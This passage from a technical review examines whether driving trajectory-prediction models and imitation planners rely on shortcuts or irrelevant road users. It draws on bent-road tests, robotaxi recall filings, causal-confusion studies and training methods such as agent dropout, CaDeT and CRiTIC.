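Differences between locations can also help a model discard spurious features. Suppose cars in adjacent lanes usually brake together in one city, where a single light controls both lanes, but not in another, where turning lanes have their own signals. Braking by the car directly ahead predicts the driver's braking in both cities. A model that has to use each feature in the same way everywhere will predict braking better if it relies on the car ahead.

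Liu, Cadei and colleagues (2021) build on this idea in *Towards Robust and Adaptive Motion Forecasting*. They divide the hidden influences on a path into invariant variables (such as physical laws), "style confounders" (differences in how people move) and spurious features. A workshop version, *Towards Robust and Adaptable Motion Forecasting*, describes the training method. The method keeps recordings from different locations separate, whereas most researchers merge them, and adds a loss term that encourages the model to rely on relations that hold in every location. Liu and colleagues report that it clearly outperformed earlier models on unfamiliar data.

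The better results are some evidence that location-specific correlations contribute to failures in other locations. They don't show that these correlations involved irrelevant road users, because locations can also differ in typical speeds or camera placement.

The kerb shortcut works in nearly every city, so an invariance loss would do little to remove it. Testing in a new city may miss the shortcut for the same reason, so deleting the parked cars is the better test.

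### Bending the road

Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, changed the road and left the traffic in place. They took scenes from the first Argoverse dataset, in which models see two seconds of a vehicle's past and predict the next three. Starting five metres ahead of the vehicle, they shifted every point of the map sideways by an amount that depended on its distance:

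$$(x,\ y) \rightarrow (x,\ y + f(x - 5))$$

Different choices of $f$ produce a single turn, two turns in opposite directions or a rippling road. For the ripple, $f(u) = \gamma_1\left(1 - \cos(2\pi\gamma_2 u)\right)$. In one illustration, $\gamma_1$ is 6 and $\gamma_2$ is 0.017, which moves the road 12 metres to the side about 34 metres ahead. The other vehicles shift with the road.

A sharp bend would be an unfair test if no car could take it at the recorded speed. The fastest a car can round a bend of radius $R$ without sliding is $\sqrt{\mu g R}$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $\mu$ is the friction coefficient, here 0.7. For a radius of 20 metres this is about 42 kilometres an hour. Bahari and colleagues lowered the speed in the vehicle's recorded past motion whenever it exceeded this limit. A simple rule-based method that follows the centre of the lane stayed on the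 road in almost every altered scene, so a correct forecast was possible.

For each scene and model, the researchers tried up to 60 alterations to find the one that pushed the forecast furthest off the road. The table shows the share of scenes in which at least one predicted point was off the road.

| Model | Original scenes | Worst alteration found |
|---|---|---|
| LaneGCN | 1% | 66% |
| WIMP | 1% | 63% |
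| DATF | 2% | 82% |

The researchers could alter more than 60% of the scenes so that a model failed. This is a worst-case figure, and the failure rate on a typical bend would be lower. With the gentlest alterations, LaneGCN's predictions left the road in 8% of scenes. The researchers also searched maps of New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico for real roads resembling the altered ones, and found some where the model failed.

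They then trained LaneGCN further on a mixture of original and altered scenes. The share of altered scenes with at least one predicted point off the road fell from 66% to 46%, and the share of all predicted points off the road fell from 23% to 14%. The average error on original scenes stayed at 1.35 metres, so ordinary testing could not show that the model had become much better at following unfamiliar bends.

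Bahari and colleagues suggest that the models may be taking a shortcut by relying on a vehicle's past movement. In most of the training scenes, that movement is enough to predict where the vehicle will go, so a model has little need to use the map. On a bent road, past movement is almost no help in predicting the coming turn. The researchers call this explanation speculation, but it fits another of their results. Of the altered scenes on which LaneGCN failed, WIMP also failed on 61% and DATF on 82%. A weakness shared by three designs is more likely to come from the dataset than from patterns that each model memorised, although sharp bends may simply be difficult for all of them.

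A correct model should change its prediction when the road is bent, because the road is a relevant feature, but not when an irrelevant agent is deleted. A model therefore fails this test by reacting too little. A model that used only the target's past movement would pass every deletion test but predict paths that leave the road when it bends.

Results from one test therefore can't substitute for results from the other. The bent-road experiment also provides little evidence about whether models infer the road from traffic, because the other vehicles moved with the road and any cue they gave was still there. It does support the broader idea that these models use the map too little. They must then rely on other information, which could be past movement in some scenes and parked cars in others.

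### Detecting unfamiliar scenes

A vehicle could drive more cautiously if it could detect when a scene was unlike its training data. In *Forecasting the Past*, De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026) describe a way to identify such scenes without changing the prediction model. They add a small network that uses the first half of a vehicle's recorded motion to forecast the second half, and calculate how much the network's internal values would have to change to reduce its error. A large change suggests that the scene is unfamiliar.

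The detector achieved an AUROC of 71.0% on Shifts, a dataset whose test scenes include cities and weather absent from training. The best earlier method achieved 56.8%. An AUROC of 71% means that the detector gives a randomly chosen unfamiliar scene a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A vehicle relying on it would still miss many unfamiliar scenes or raise many false alarms.

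The detector also exceeded 70% on Argoverse after the researchers removed left turns, right turns or fast driving from the training data. These results were less stable, and unfamiliar scenes often received lower scores than familiar ones, although the method relies on unfamiliar scenes scoring higher. The researchers attribute this to poor training after they removed so many paths.

A better detector could help explain the deletion results. If emptied scenes cause errors because they are unusual, the forecasts that change most should come from the scenes the detector scores as most unusual. Large changes should also appear in scenes it scores as ordinary if the model had been relying on particular cars. De Vita and colleagues did not test deleted agents, and a detector built around the target's own past movement might miss the removal of forty parked cars.

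### Mispredictions behind vehicle recalls

Wrong forecasts have also contributed to collisions on public roads. US manufacturers must report safety defects to the road-safety regulator, NHTSA, and several robotaxi companies have identified prediction as the problem in recall filings.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) covers 444 vehicles. On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a tow truck was driving straight along a shared turn lane, pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. The pickup stuck out into the lane to the right, and a Waymo car approaching from behind hit it. The tow truck carried on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was injured.

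According to the filing, the software may have incorrectly predicted the movement of a towed vehicle that stayed at an angle instead of following directly behind the vehicle towing it. The filing lists the cause of the defect as "NR" (not reported). Waymo does not say what the software predicted, which inputs it used or whether a learned model produced the error. The filing therefore can't confirm one possible cause, that a model relied on vehicles nearly always travelling in the direction they point. The second collision doesn't help identify the cause, because two cars running the same software would be just as likely to repeat an error that came from memorisation as one that came from a shortcut.

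The company's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) describes how a Cruise robotaxi hit an articulated bus at about 10 miles an hour in San Francisco on 23 March 2023. The bus pulled out from a stop ahead of the car, and the software at first detected both of its sections. As the bus moved into the lane, its rear section hid the front one, and the bus then slowed down. The software treated the hidden front section as still moving forward and predicted that the rear would follow it, so the car braked too late. Cruise says that the bus had behaved predictably.

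The cause field in this filing also reads "NR", although the description of the defect explains the mechanism fairly well. The software was relying on a relevant feature, because the front of a bus determines where the rear goes. It failed because it kept using an outdated assumption about the front after the front was hidden from view. Cruise traced the fault to a software release from 12 January 2023 and replaced that release two days after the collision, but doesn't say whether the release changed a trained model or a hand-written rule.

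In April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) names a cause, saying that at speeds above 40 miles an hour its vehicle may make an "inaccurately confident prediction" of what another vehicle will do. NHTSA (2025) describes the other vehicle as approaching slowly from the side and stopping. This places the fault in the probabilities, which minADE ignores, so a model could score well on minADE and still cause such a collision by treating the stop as very unlikely.

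Waymo's more recent recalls involve other kinds of failure. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns cars that set off again while a school bus's lights were still flashing. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) followed a car's encounter with a flooded road, and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns driving at speed through freeway construction zones.

In the Waymo, Cruise and Zoox collisions, the software mispredicted a vehicle directly in the car's way, and the towed pickup and the half-hidden bus were unusual. Unfamiliarity is therefore a better explanation for the errors than irrelevant traffic, but the filings don't rule out an effect from that traffic. The companies could test for one by replaying the recorded scenes with the background vehicles removed. If the forecast for the pickup or the bus became correct, the background vehicles had been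 affecting it.

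## Evidence from planners that imitate human drivers

An imitation planner learns from recordings to predict what a human driver would do next, and the car then acts on the prediction. The models in the 2022 deletion experiments did almost the same task when they forecast the recording car's path. A wrong forecast of another car doesn't change where that car goes, but a wrong plan can take the planner's own car somewhere the human driver never went, and the planner then has to continue from there.

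In an open-loop test, researchers compare a planner's planned path with the one a human driver took in a recording. The planner's next input comes from the recording, regardless of what it planned. In a closed-loop test, the planner controls a car on a road or in a simulator, so its inputs depend on its earlier decisions.

Open-loop and closed-loop tests can give opposite results. Suppose a driver brakes for three seconds in every minute, and a recording has ten readings a second. A planner that repeats the driver's last action is wrong at only two of the 600 readings in each minute, when the braking starts and when it stops, so its open-loop accuracy is 99.7%. In a closed-loop test, the planner repeats its own last action, so if it isn't braking at the start, it never brakes.

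### Causal confusion

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes planners that learn to respond to something that accompanies a driver's action instead of to its cause. In its example, two planners learn to drive from the same camera images, but the dashboard is hidden from one of them. The other planner's images show a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, and it learns to brake when the light is on. The planner without the dashboard has to learn to brake for pedestrians. Both do well on the recordings, but the planner with more information drives badly because the light only comes on after the car has started braking.

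The researchers reproduced the effect in five simple control tasks, including the video game Pong. They trained one network on the normal input and an identical one on input that also included the expert's previous action, for example as a number in the corner of the screen. Both had almost no error on held-out demonstrations. When the networks performed the tasks themselves, the one with the extra information needed many more training demonstrations to do as well as the other, or failed altogether. In Pong, it scored worse despite having a lower validation loss.

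De Haan and colleagues cite a driving experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The experiment compared two planners that were identical except that only one learned with the car's past positions. Perplexity measures error on held-out recordings, and lower is better.

| | With past positions | Without past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.834 | 0.989 |
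| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The collision counts vary too much to be conclusive on their own, but the planner without past positions also drove almost twice as far.

Adding past positions to the planner's input lowered its error on held-out recordings by 16%, whereas overfitting in the strict sense would have raised it. The planner had learned a shortcut that fails only when its own actions replace the driver's. Choosing between the two planners by their error on held-out recordings would therefore select the one that drives worse. Both planners may also have memorised some patterns, but that cannot explain why past positions reduced this error.

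More demonstrations closed the gap in some of the control tasks, but memorisation may not have caused the gap. A larger set also contains more moments when the expert changes action, and the shortcut fails at those moments.

De Haan and colleagues also tested whether relying on the extra input caused the failures. They trained one network to act on any subset of its inputs, then searched for the subset that earned the most reward. In two of the tasks, the search kept the true causes and discarded the previous action, and the reward rose close to that of the network that had never received the previous action. Deletion experiments on driving models lack this kind of evidence for link 3 of the overfitting explanation, the claim that using irrelevant inputs causes the errors. However, the researchers had added the misleading input themselves, and it revealed the expert's last action rather than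 another road user's movement.

### Past motion in ChauffeurNet

Waymo researchers had already tried to prevent this problem in ChauffeurNet (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018), a planner meant for real roads and trained on about 60 days of human driving. Its input was overhead drawings of the road, the route, other road users and the car's own positions over the last eight seconds. They warned that the planner could "cheat" by extending the car's past motion. For example, it might learn to stop at a stop sign only if the car was already slowing down, and so never stop when it was controlling the car. They therefore removed the past positions from half of the training examples, leaving only the current one.

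They don't report how much this helped, since all five versions they compared used it. But their comparison shows that causal confusion is not the only reason imitation planners fail. The simplest version only imitated the recordings, while the most complete one also trained on artificially disturbed paths, with penalties for colliding or leaving the road, and ignored the human's path in half of the examples.

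On 10,000 recorded examples, the simplest version had lower error than the fullest. In 20 variations of a closed-loop simulation, the car started off-centre and at an angle on the approach to a bend. The simplest version never recovered, while the fullest always did. When a parked car partly blocked the road, the simplest version hit it about half the time and the fullest 10% of the time. Both versions had trained with past positions removed from half of the examples, so this removal cannot account for the difference. A likelier reason is that the simplest version had hardly any training examples of a car that was off course. This resembles the sparse-scene explanation for the deletion results.

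Bansal and colleagues also ran the fullest version of the planner in 20 scenarios with and without stop signs, and in 20 with and without other vehicles, and it behaved correctly every time. This shows that the planner responded to relevant features, but it doesn't rule out that the planner also reacted to irrelevant ones, such as parked cars on another street.

### Planning without cameras

Later studies found that open-loop scores on nuScenes are a very poor measure of whether a planner uses its surroundings. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained a small network that received no camera or laser data. Its input was 21 numbers describing the car's last four positions, its speed and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. Its plans for the next three seconds were off by 0.29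 metres on average, compared with 0.37 metres for VAD-Base, a leading planner that also used cameras.

The network's error was 0.97 metres when its only input was past positions. Adding acceleration lowered the error to 0.49, then adding speed lowered it to 0.35 and adding the command lowered it to 0.29. The command contains some information about the path the network has to predict, because it is set to "left" or "right" whenever the recorded car later moves more than two metres to that side. Zhai and colleagues call their network an impractical toy and present it as a criticism of the benchmark.

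In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) removed the past positions too, in case they leaked information about the answer. Their version, Ego-MLP, used only the car's current motion and the command. The table compares it with two camera-based planners and with a rule that continues straight on at the current speed. The last column is the rate at which plans crossed the edge of the road.

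| Planner | Receives the car's own motion | Average error (m) | Road-edge crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego-MLP, no cameras | Yes | 0.35 | 2.93% |
| Straight on, no cameras | Yes | 0.83 | 8.62% |
| VAD | Yes | 0.37 | 2.47% |
| VAD | No | 1.25 | 3.82% |
| UniAD | Yes | 0.46 | 1.59% |
| UniAD | No | 1.03 | 1.93% |

When Li and colleagues gave VAD blank images, it could no longer detect anything around it, but its plans got only slightly worse. Changing its speed input altered the plans greatly, and a false reading of 100 metres a second made them absurd. The researchers attribute this partly to the data, since the car drives straight in 73.9% of nuScenes.

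They describe the car's own motion as a potential cause of "overfitting", but using it improved scores on held-out recordings, so "shortcut" is the better word. Still, every competent planner should use the car's speed, because it limits where the car can be in three seconds. The fault is relying on speed so heavily that the view ahead hardly matters. The cameras did contribute something that the average error didn't show, since UniAD's plans crossed the road edge about half as often as Ego-MLP's.

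These results are strong evidence that driving models learn shortcuts, but weak evidence that they rely on irrelevant road users. A planner that mostly extrapolates the car's own past motion makes little use of information about any other road user, much like the 2021 prediction models that ignored nearby road users.

### An audit of one planner, agent by agent

In *CADET*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much the SparseDrive planner relied on each road user it detected. (Their method is unrelated to CaDeT, the prediction model by Pourkeshavarz and colleagues.) They ran the trained planner on 81 nuScenes frames, erased its internal representation of one road user at a time, and recorded the relative change in the plan. This gave 4,016 measurements, about 50 per frame.

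To decide which agents mattered, they scored each one with a geometric rule:

$$\rho = c \cdot \max(\pi, \tau) \cdot \omega$$

Here $c$ is the detector's confidence that the agent exists, $\pi$ measures how much the agent's expected path overlaps the car's, $\tau$ rises as a collision gets closer, and $\omega$ gives more weight to agent types such as pedestrians. The researchers counted agents scoring at least 0.6 as causal and those below 0.2 as irrelevant. The rule doesn't depend on correlations between agents and driving in the training data, so a shortcut that holds throughout nuScenes cannot make an agent look relevant.

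Erasing a causal agent changed the plan by 0.046 on average, about 9.5 times as much as erasing an irrelevant one (0.005). But erasing the most influential irrelevant agent in each frame changed the plan by 0.048 on average, about as much as erasing a typical causal agent.

That comparison exaggerates the problem because it is between a maximum and an average. Each frame had roughly 40 irrelevant agents, and the largest of 40 values will be well above the mean even if nothing is wrong. If their influences followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.005, the largest would average about 0.021. The observed figure is more than twice that, so a few irrelevant agents probably did have an unusually large influence on the plan.

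Irrelevant agents also have a larger combined effect than the ratio suggests, because there are so many of them. Erasing all of them at once changed the plan by about 0.11, which is more than twice the effect of an average causal agent if both figures use the same scale. The 2022 deletion experiments had a similar result.

Guo and colleagues then erased only the irrelevant agents on which the planner relied heavily. Its average error rose from 0.89 to 0.96 metres. They take the small change as proof that displacement error can't detect reliance on irrelevant agents. But the 8% increase is similar to the losses in the 2022 deletions, and would be expected if the planner had been using those agents as a useful shortcut. It could also mean that the planner handles erased agents badly, or that the geometric rule wrongly labelled some relevant agents as irrelevant. For example, a parked car about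 to pull out may score close to zero.

The sample is very small, at 81 frames. Two 20-second nuScenes recordings contain about that many, and neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene. The researchers cleared the planner's memory before each frame and did not let it drive. They audited only one trained copy, so the results can't show whether its reliance came from memorised patterns or shortcuts, or whether that reliance grew during training.

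They tested the audit on 400 artificial scenes, using a simple planner programmed to brake for roadside objects such as mailboxes. Of the objects the audit flagged, 95% were ones the planner had wrongly relied on, compared with 34% for a method that measured only influence. The audit can therefore find planted faults of the kind it was designed for, but this test does not measure how common such faults are in real planners.

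### CausalVAD under noise

In *CausalVAD*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to train a planner that depends less on spurious relations. They grouped the internal features of an existing VAD model into typical contexts, such as common kinds of road layout. They then trained a new version from scratch, with added modules that estimate how much of each feature comes from context and subtract some of it. On nuScenes, average error fell from 0.74 metres for the small baseline, VAD-tiny, to 0.54 metres for CausalVAD, and the collision rate fell from 0.44% to 0.11%.

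To induce causal confusion, the researchers falsified the speed that each planner received. The table gives the average error in metres.

| Speed given to the planner | VAD-tiny | CausalVAD |
|---|---|---|
| True speed | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Zero | 6.94 | 4.80 |
| Half the true speed | 3.80 | 2.84 |
| 1.5 times the true speed | 4.08 | 3.26 |
| 100 m/s | 18.31 | 6.01 |

CausalVAD's error rose less in every case, but it was still about nine times its normal value when the speed was zero, roughly the same multiple as for VAD-tiny. Its advantage was clearest at 100 metres a second (360 kilometres an hour). Tang and colleagues interpret the smaller increases as reduced dependence on a spurious cue. But current speed does affect where the car can go, so a smaller reaction to a false reading may only mean that the planner checks it against other inputs.

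Their description of the baseline is also puzzling, because they say that VAD-tiny received no information about the car's own state, yet its error rose ninefold when they set the speed to zero. The speed may have entered through an earlier module that builds the overhead view. Li and colleagues found that the official VAD-Base uses the car's state in that module even when its planning module does not.

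A test that bears more directly on irrelevant road users added random noise to the planner's internal features for other road users. At the highest noise level, VAD-tiny's error rose by 0.24 metres and CausalVAD's by 0.09. Noise in the map features raised their errors by 1.61 and 0.32 metres, respectively. However, the test added noise to relevant and irrelevant road users alike, and a planner that ignored all of them would have shown no increase in error.

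CausalVAD also did better in Bench2Drive, a closed-loop simulator, where it completed 19.4% of its routes successfully, compared with 14.2% for VAD-tiny. With the speed reading set to zero, the rates fell to 4.5% for CausalVAD and 2.3% for VAD-tiny. The advantage carried over to closed-loop driving, but both planners still depended heavily on the speed reading.

### Whether stated reasons match the driving

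Some newer planners are vision-language-action models, which produce a written explanation as well as a path. An explanation that names the right cause would be reassuring if the path depended on it. Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, a study from September, tested this with 7,285 questions about nuScenes scenes. They sorted visible objects into three groups:

- active objects, whose removal would change what the car is doing;
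- dormant ones, such as a pedestrian at a crossing, which could start to matter within half a second;
- distractors, which do neither.

The best of 13 models answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 45.8% for random guessing. The ten models built for driving were on average 6.8 percentage points more accurate on active objects than on distractors, while the three general-purpose models were 6.5 points less accurate on active objects. Chembu and colleagues conclude that driving models attribute too much influence to conspicuous but irrelevant objects. But a general tendency to answer "yes" could produce the same gap. A wrong answer about a distractor, such as a parked van, also doesn't show that the object affected the model's path.

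Across the 13 models, the correlation between the share of correct answers and the error of the planned path was −0.1. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5, so this is weak evidence that the two are unrelated.

Chembu and colleagues also had models plan paths in altered situations, such as a green light turning red, and compared them with 1,000 reference paths. Many models kept to their original path, swerved wildly or stopped. The reference paths came from software, since nobody can record what the driver would have done. A language model drafted the labels of what mattered in each scene, and human reviewers corrected 46% of the drafts.

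The most direct test replaced a model's written reasoning with reasoning that called for different behaviour. The path planned by Alpamayo 1.5 did not change, and neither did the path planned by another model, OpenREAD, as long as the model received images of the road. In those cases the written reasoning wasn't guiding the plan, but the test used only one scene.

In *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, Oh and Lee (2026) trained five small open models on videos of accidents and ordinary driving. They trained the models with and without counterfactual reasoning, such as "the accident would not have happened if the van had not been there", before each decision to stop, slow down or keep going.

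The reasoning made the models more cautious whether or not there was danger. On ordinary videos without an accident, one version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B planned to stop or slow down in 69% of them, compared with 25% without the reasoning. In a separate test on ordinary driving data, a model trained with counterfactual reasoning planned fewer sideways manoeuvres. Where the human driver had moved at least half a metre sideways, the model did so in 5.6% of scenes, compared with 18.9% without the reasoning. Because most nuScenes driving is straight, planning fewer sideways manoeuvres could lower average error without any better understanding of the scene.

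Oh and Lee then masked parts of each video from before the collision. The table shows how often this changed the decision in three of the models.

| Model | Counterfactual reasoning | Cause of the accident masked | Irrelevant object masked | Background masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | No | 45.7% | 45.7% | 45.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Yes | 52.4% | 54.6% | 51.9% |
| InternVL2-2B | No | 40.8% | 36.7% | 38.5% |
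| InternVL2-2B | Yes | 45.1% | 40.4% | 41.6% |
| VideoLLaMA2-7B | No | 43.4% | 39.6% | 41.4% |
| VideoLLaMA2-7B | Yes | 50.8% | 51.9% | 51.3% |

People changed their decisions mostly when the cause of the accident disappeared. The models' decisions depended little on which part of the video was edited, with or without the reasoning. Irrelevant objects can therefore affect these models' decisions, but the results don't fit well with a learned link between particular objects and decisions, because masking empty background had about the same effect. A model that reacted to almost any edit, or whose answers varied from run to run, would produce similar figures. Running each unedited video twice would show how much of the change was random.

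## Training changes meant to reduce reliance on irrelevant agents

If overfitting to irrelevant agents makes forecasts unstable, training that discourages it should make them more stable. Several groups have tried such training, and their models' forecasts changed less when non-causal agents were deleted. But this can also happen because a model responds less to every neighbour, including those that influence the driver.

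Navarro and colleagues warn that a weak model may lose little accuracy in unfamiliar scenes "simply because it had little to lose". They therefore give each model two scores. The quality score compares its errors with those of a simple model that sees only the target's own past movement. The stability score compares its errors with those it makes when the researchers split the scenes at random. Averaged over three kinds of unfamiliar scene, the simple model was the most stable, scoring 1.03 against 0.84 to 0.99 for the four full models, although all four predicted paths much more accurately. (One of the three tests used mostly straight roads, which suits a model that only extends past movement.)

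The 2022 deletion study contains a similar case. When Roelofs and colleagues deleted the non-causal agents, Wayformer's candidate paths moved 1.4 centimetres for the most similar pair, less than any other model's. But its paths also moved least when the causal agents were deleted, at 1.6 centimetres. The researchers concluded that Wayformer was less sensitive to removing agents in general.

A fair test of a training change therefore has to measure the model's error on ordinary scenes, its response to deleting non-causal agents and its response to deleting causal ones. Of the tests on driving data described here, only the one by Jost and colleagues measured all three.

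### Dropping agents at random during training

The simplest remedy is to remove some agents from the training scenes and keep the target's recorded path as the correct answer. Roelofs and colleagues retrained MultiPath++-All in two ways. In one, they gave each context agent (any agent that the Waymo challenge does not ask models to predict) a 10% chance of being dropped. In the other, they did this only for static context agents, such as parked cars. The table shows the results when they then deleted all non-causal agents from the validation scenes.

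| Agents dropped in training | Original minADE (m) | minADE after deletion (m) | Net rise | Abs(Δ) (m) | Relative sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.900 | 0.945 | 5.0% | 0.226 | 25.1% |
| Any context agent | 0.948 | 0.988 | 4.2% | 0.209 | 22.0% |
| Static context agents | 0.819 | 0.837 | 2.2% | 0.183 | 22.3% |

Dropping static agents lowered Abs(Δ) by 19% and made the model 9% more accurate on ordinary scenes. Dropping any context agent lowered Abs(Δ) by 8% but made the model 5% less accurate. The researchers suggest that static agents worked better because they are less likely to be causal. If training removes the car that a driver is braking for, the recorded path still shows the braking, so the model learns that drivers sometimes brake for no visible reason. It may rely less on other agents as a result, even when they matter.

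The least accurate of the three models has the lowest relative sensitivity, so anyone choosing by that figure alone would pick the wrong model.

In their survey of motion prediction, Wang and colleagues report that dropping non-target agents with a probability of 10% works well on both Argoverse and Waymo data, and that many developers now do it. However, accuracy fell in the 2022 trial, so it may not help every model.

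In another trial, Roelofs and colleagues used the human labels to drop only non-causal agents. They added altered copies of about 30,000 labelled validation scenes to the training data and tested on the remaining validation scenes. Compared with a MultiPath++ baseline, this lowered minADE on the original scenes from 0.395 to 0.373 metres and Abs(Δ) from 0.150 to 0.138. Relative sensitivity fell only from 38.0% to 37.0%, and the average loss of accuracy when agents were deleted from test scenes rose slightly, from 0.013 to 0.016 metres.

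This trial targeted reliance on non-causal agents more precisely than the others did, so its small effect on relative sensitivity is some evidence against the view that such reliance is the main problem. However, the intervention was weak, because only about 6% of the distinct training scenes had labels. The baseline also seems to have trained on the altered copies, which would hide part of the benefit.

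### Why dropping agents cannot identify the cause

Randomly dropping agents makes memorisation harder because a scene looks different each time the model trains on it. If each agent has a 10% chance of being removed, an arrangement of nine parked cars stays intact only 39% of the time. The model has to learn a way of predicting that still works when a few of them are missing.

Dropping agents during training also gives the model scenes with fewer agents, so test scenes with agents removed become less unfamiliar. Roelofs and colleagues offer both this and reduced reliance on irrelevant agents as explanations for the improvement. Either would reduce sensitivity, so the reduction doesn't show which explanation is right.

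Comparing removal rates could help show whether the models fail mainly because nearly empty scenes are unfamiliar. With a 10% chance of removing each irrelevant agent, a training scene with 40 of them keeps about 36, which makes it hardly closer to the nearly empty test scene. With an 80% chance, it keeps about 8. If unfamiliarity were the main cause, the higher rate should reduce sensitivity much more, even if it harmed accuracy. The researchers also tried 50% and 80%, but they report only that 10% was best, without giving the other results.

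Dropping static agents in training also improved accuracy on ordinary validation scenes, lowering the minADE by 0.081 metres, compared with 0.047 metres from doubling the training data from half the dataset to all of it. Validation scenes are mostly crowded, so practice with empty roads should hardly reduce the average error, whereas less memorisation should. The improvement therefore suggests that the augmentation limited overfitting, although it doesn't establish that this was why sensitivity fell.

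The kerb shortcut would probably survive a 10% dropout, because most of the parked cars would still be there.

Rahimi and colleagues also found little benefit from dropping irrelevant neighbours when they added simulated crowds to recordings of basketball players. The average error was 0.567 metres without dropping, 0.569 with it, and 0.544 with their ranking-based training.

### CaDeT: swapping the features labelled spurious

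CaDeT changes the model's internal features rather than editing the scene. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues want the model to sort those features into causal and spurious ones without human labels.

The model represents agents and lanes as a network of connected points and compares the target with each neighbour to get a score, $q \cdot k$. It turns the scores into two sets of weights:

$$\alpha_C = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{q \cdot k}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \alpha_S = \text{softmax}\left(-\frac{q \cdot k}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

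Here $d$ is the number of features, and softmax converts scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Suppose three neighbours have scaled scores of 2, 0 and −1. Their causal weights are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and their spurious weights are 0.04, 0.26 and 0.71. A neighbour that contributes a lot to the causal summary therefore contributes little to the spurious one.

During training, the model replaces the spurious summary with random alternatives. It draws these from a distribution based on how much the features vary within the current batch of scenes, to keep them realistic. The training loss is

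$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overall}} = \mathcal{L} + \lambda\,\text{Var}_i\left(\mathcal{L}_i\right)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the prediction loss using only the causal summary, $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the loss when the model also receives the $i$-th replacement, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If three replacements give losses of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, the variance is 0.02. If all three give 0.6, it is zero, although the average loss is the same. The penalty thus pushes the model to perform equally well whatever the spurious summary contains. When the trained model makes forecasts, it uses only the causal summary.

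This loss has no term for whether an agent influenced the driver. If a row of parked cars helps predict paths throughout the training data, including it in the causal summary lowers the prediction loss, and the swaps don't change that summary. The method therefore seems better suited to unreliable features than to shortcuts that hold across the whole dataset.

CaDeT's results are still good. Among models trained to predict only the recording car, deleting all non-causal agents gave an Abs(Δ) of 0.026 metres for CaDeT and 0.072 metres for MTR. CaDeT was also more accurate before the deletion, with a minADE of 0.253 metres compared with MTR's 0.339, and its average error rose by only 0.001 metres afterwards.

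The comparison between models trained on all agents is less certain. CaDeT's Abs(Δ) was again 0.026 metres, against 0.075 for MTR. But *Curb Your Attention* reports identical results for an MTR trained on 20% of the data. If both papers used the same run, CaDeT was trained on five times as much data as the MTR it was compared with.

CaDeT's remaining sensitivity also differed between the two versions. In the version trained only on the recording car, gains and losses in accuracy almost cancelled out. In the version trained on all agents, the average error rose by 0.015 metres, so losses made up about four fifths of the total change. That version may still have relied on useful information from the deleted agents, or the emptied scenes may have disrupted its predictions.

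Pourkeshavarz and colleagues did not delete causal agents, so their results don't show whether CaDeT still responds properly to the cars that matter. Its accuracy suggests it uses some of them, since other models do much worse on Waymo scenes without neighbours. When they removed parts of the method one at a time, they measured only accuracy. The full method lowered the minADE on Argoverse 2 from 0.93 to 0.71 metres. Removing a shortcut should not improve validation scores like this, but reducing memorisation or making better use of the scene could.

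In a further test, the models were trained on three cities and tested on others in the same dataset. CaDeT's error was 0.638 metres, against 0.897 for Forecast-MAE. Oddly, CaDeT did better in the unseen cities than in the ordinary test, where its error was 0.713 metres. The paper gives Forecast-MAE's error in the ordinary test as 0.837 metres here but 0.712 elsewhere, apparently for the same setting, so the size of CaDeT's advantage is hard to trust.

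### CRiTIC: choosing which neighbours to attend to

CRiTIC, the model in *Curb Your Attention*, selects neighbours explicitly. It first encodes each agent's track and nearby map separately, so that information about one agent does not leak into another's features. A second network then estimates how likely each agent is to influence each of the others, producing a graph of links with strengths between 0 and 1.

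A penalty keeps most links between agents weak. During training, the model also reconstructs hidden parts of an agent's features from the agents linked to it, which should encourage links that carry information.

The graph then controls attention, the mechanism by which the prediction network draws on other agents. During training, the output for each agent is

$$(\Phi \odot A)\,V + \alpha\,\big(\Phi \odot (1 - A)\big)\,N$$

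where $\Phi$ holds the ordinary attention weights, $A$ the link strengths, $V$ the agents' features and $N$ random noise, $\alpha$ sets the amount of noise, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. If a neighbour has an attention weight of 0.2 and a link strength of 0.9, its features enter with a weight of 0.18 and noise with a weight of $0.02\alpha$. With a link strength of 0.1, the features get only 0.02 and the noise gets $0.18\alpha$. Attending to an agent without a link therefore makes the forecast worse. Outside training, the noise is switched off and a threshold turns each link fully on or off.

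The researchers base their idea of influence on Granger causality, in which one agent "causes" another if the first agent's past movement improves forecasts of the second beyond what the second's own past provides. Many shortcuts pass this test. For example, braking in the next lane can help predict a car's braking if both lanes respond to the same traffic light and the next lane usually reacts first. The researchers leave common causes like this light to future work.

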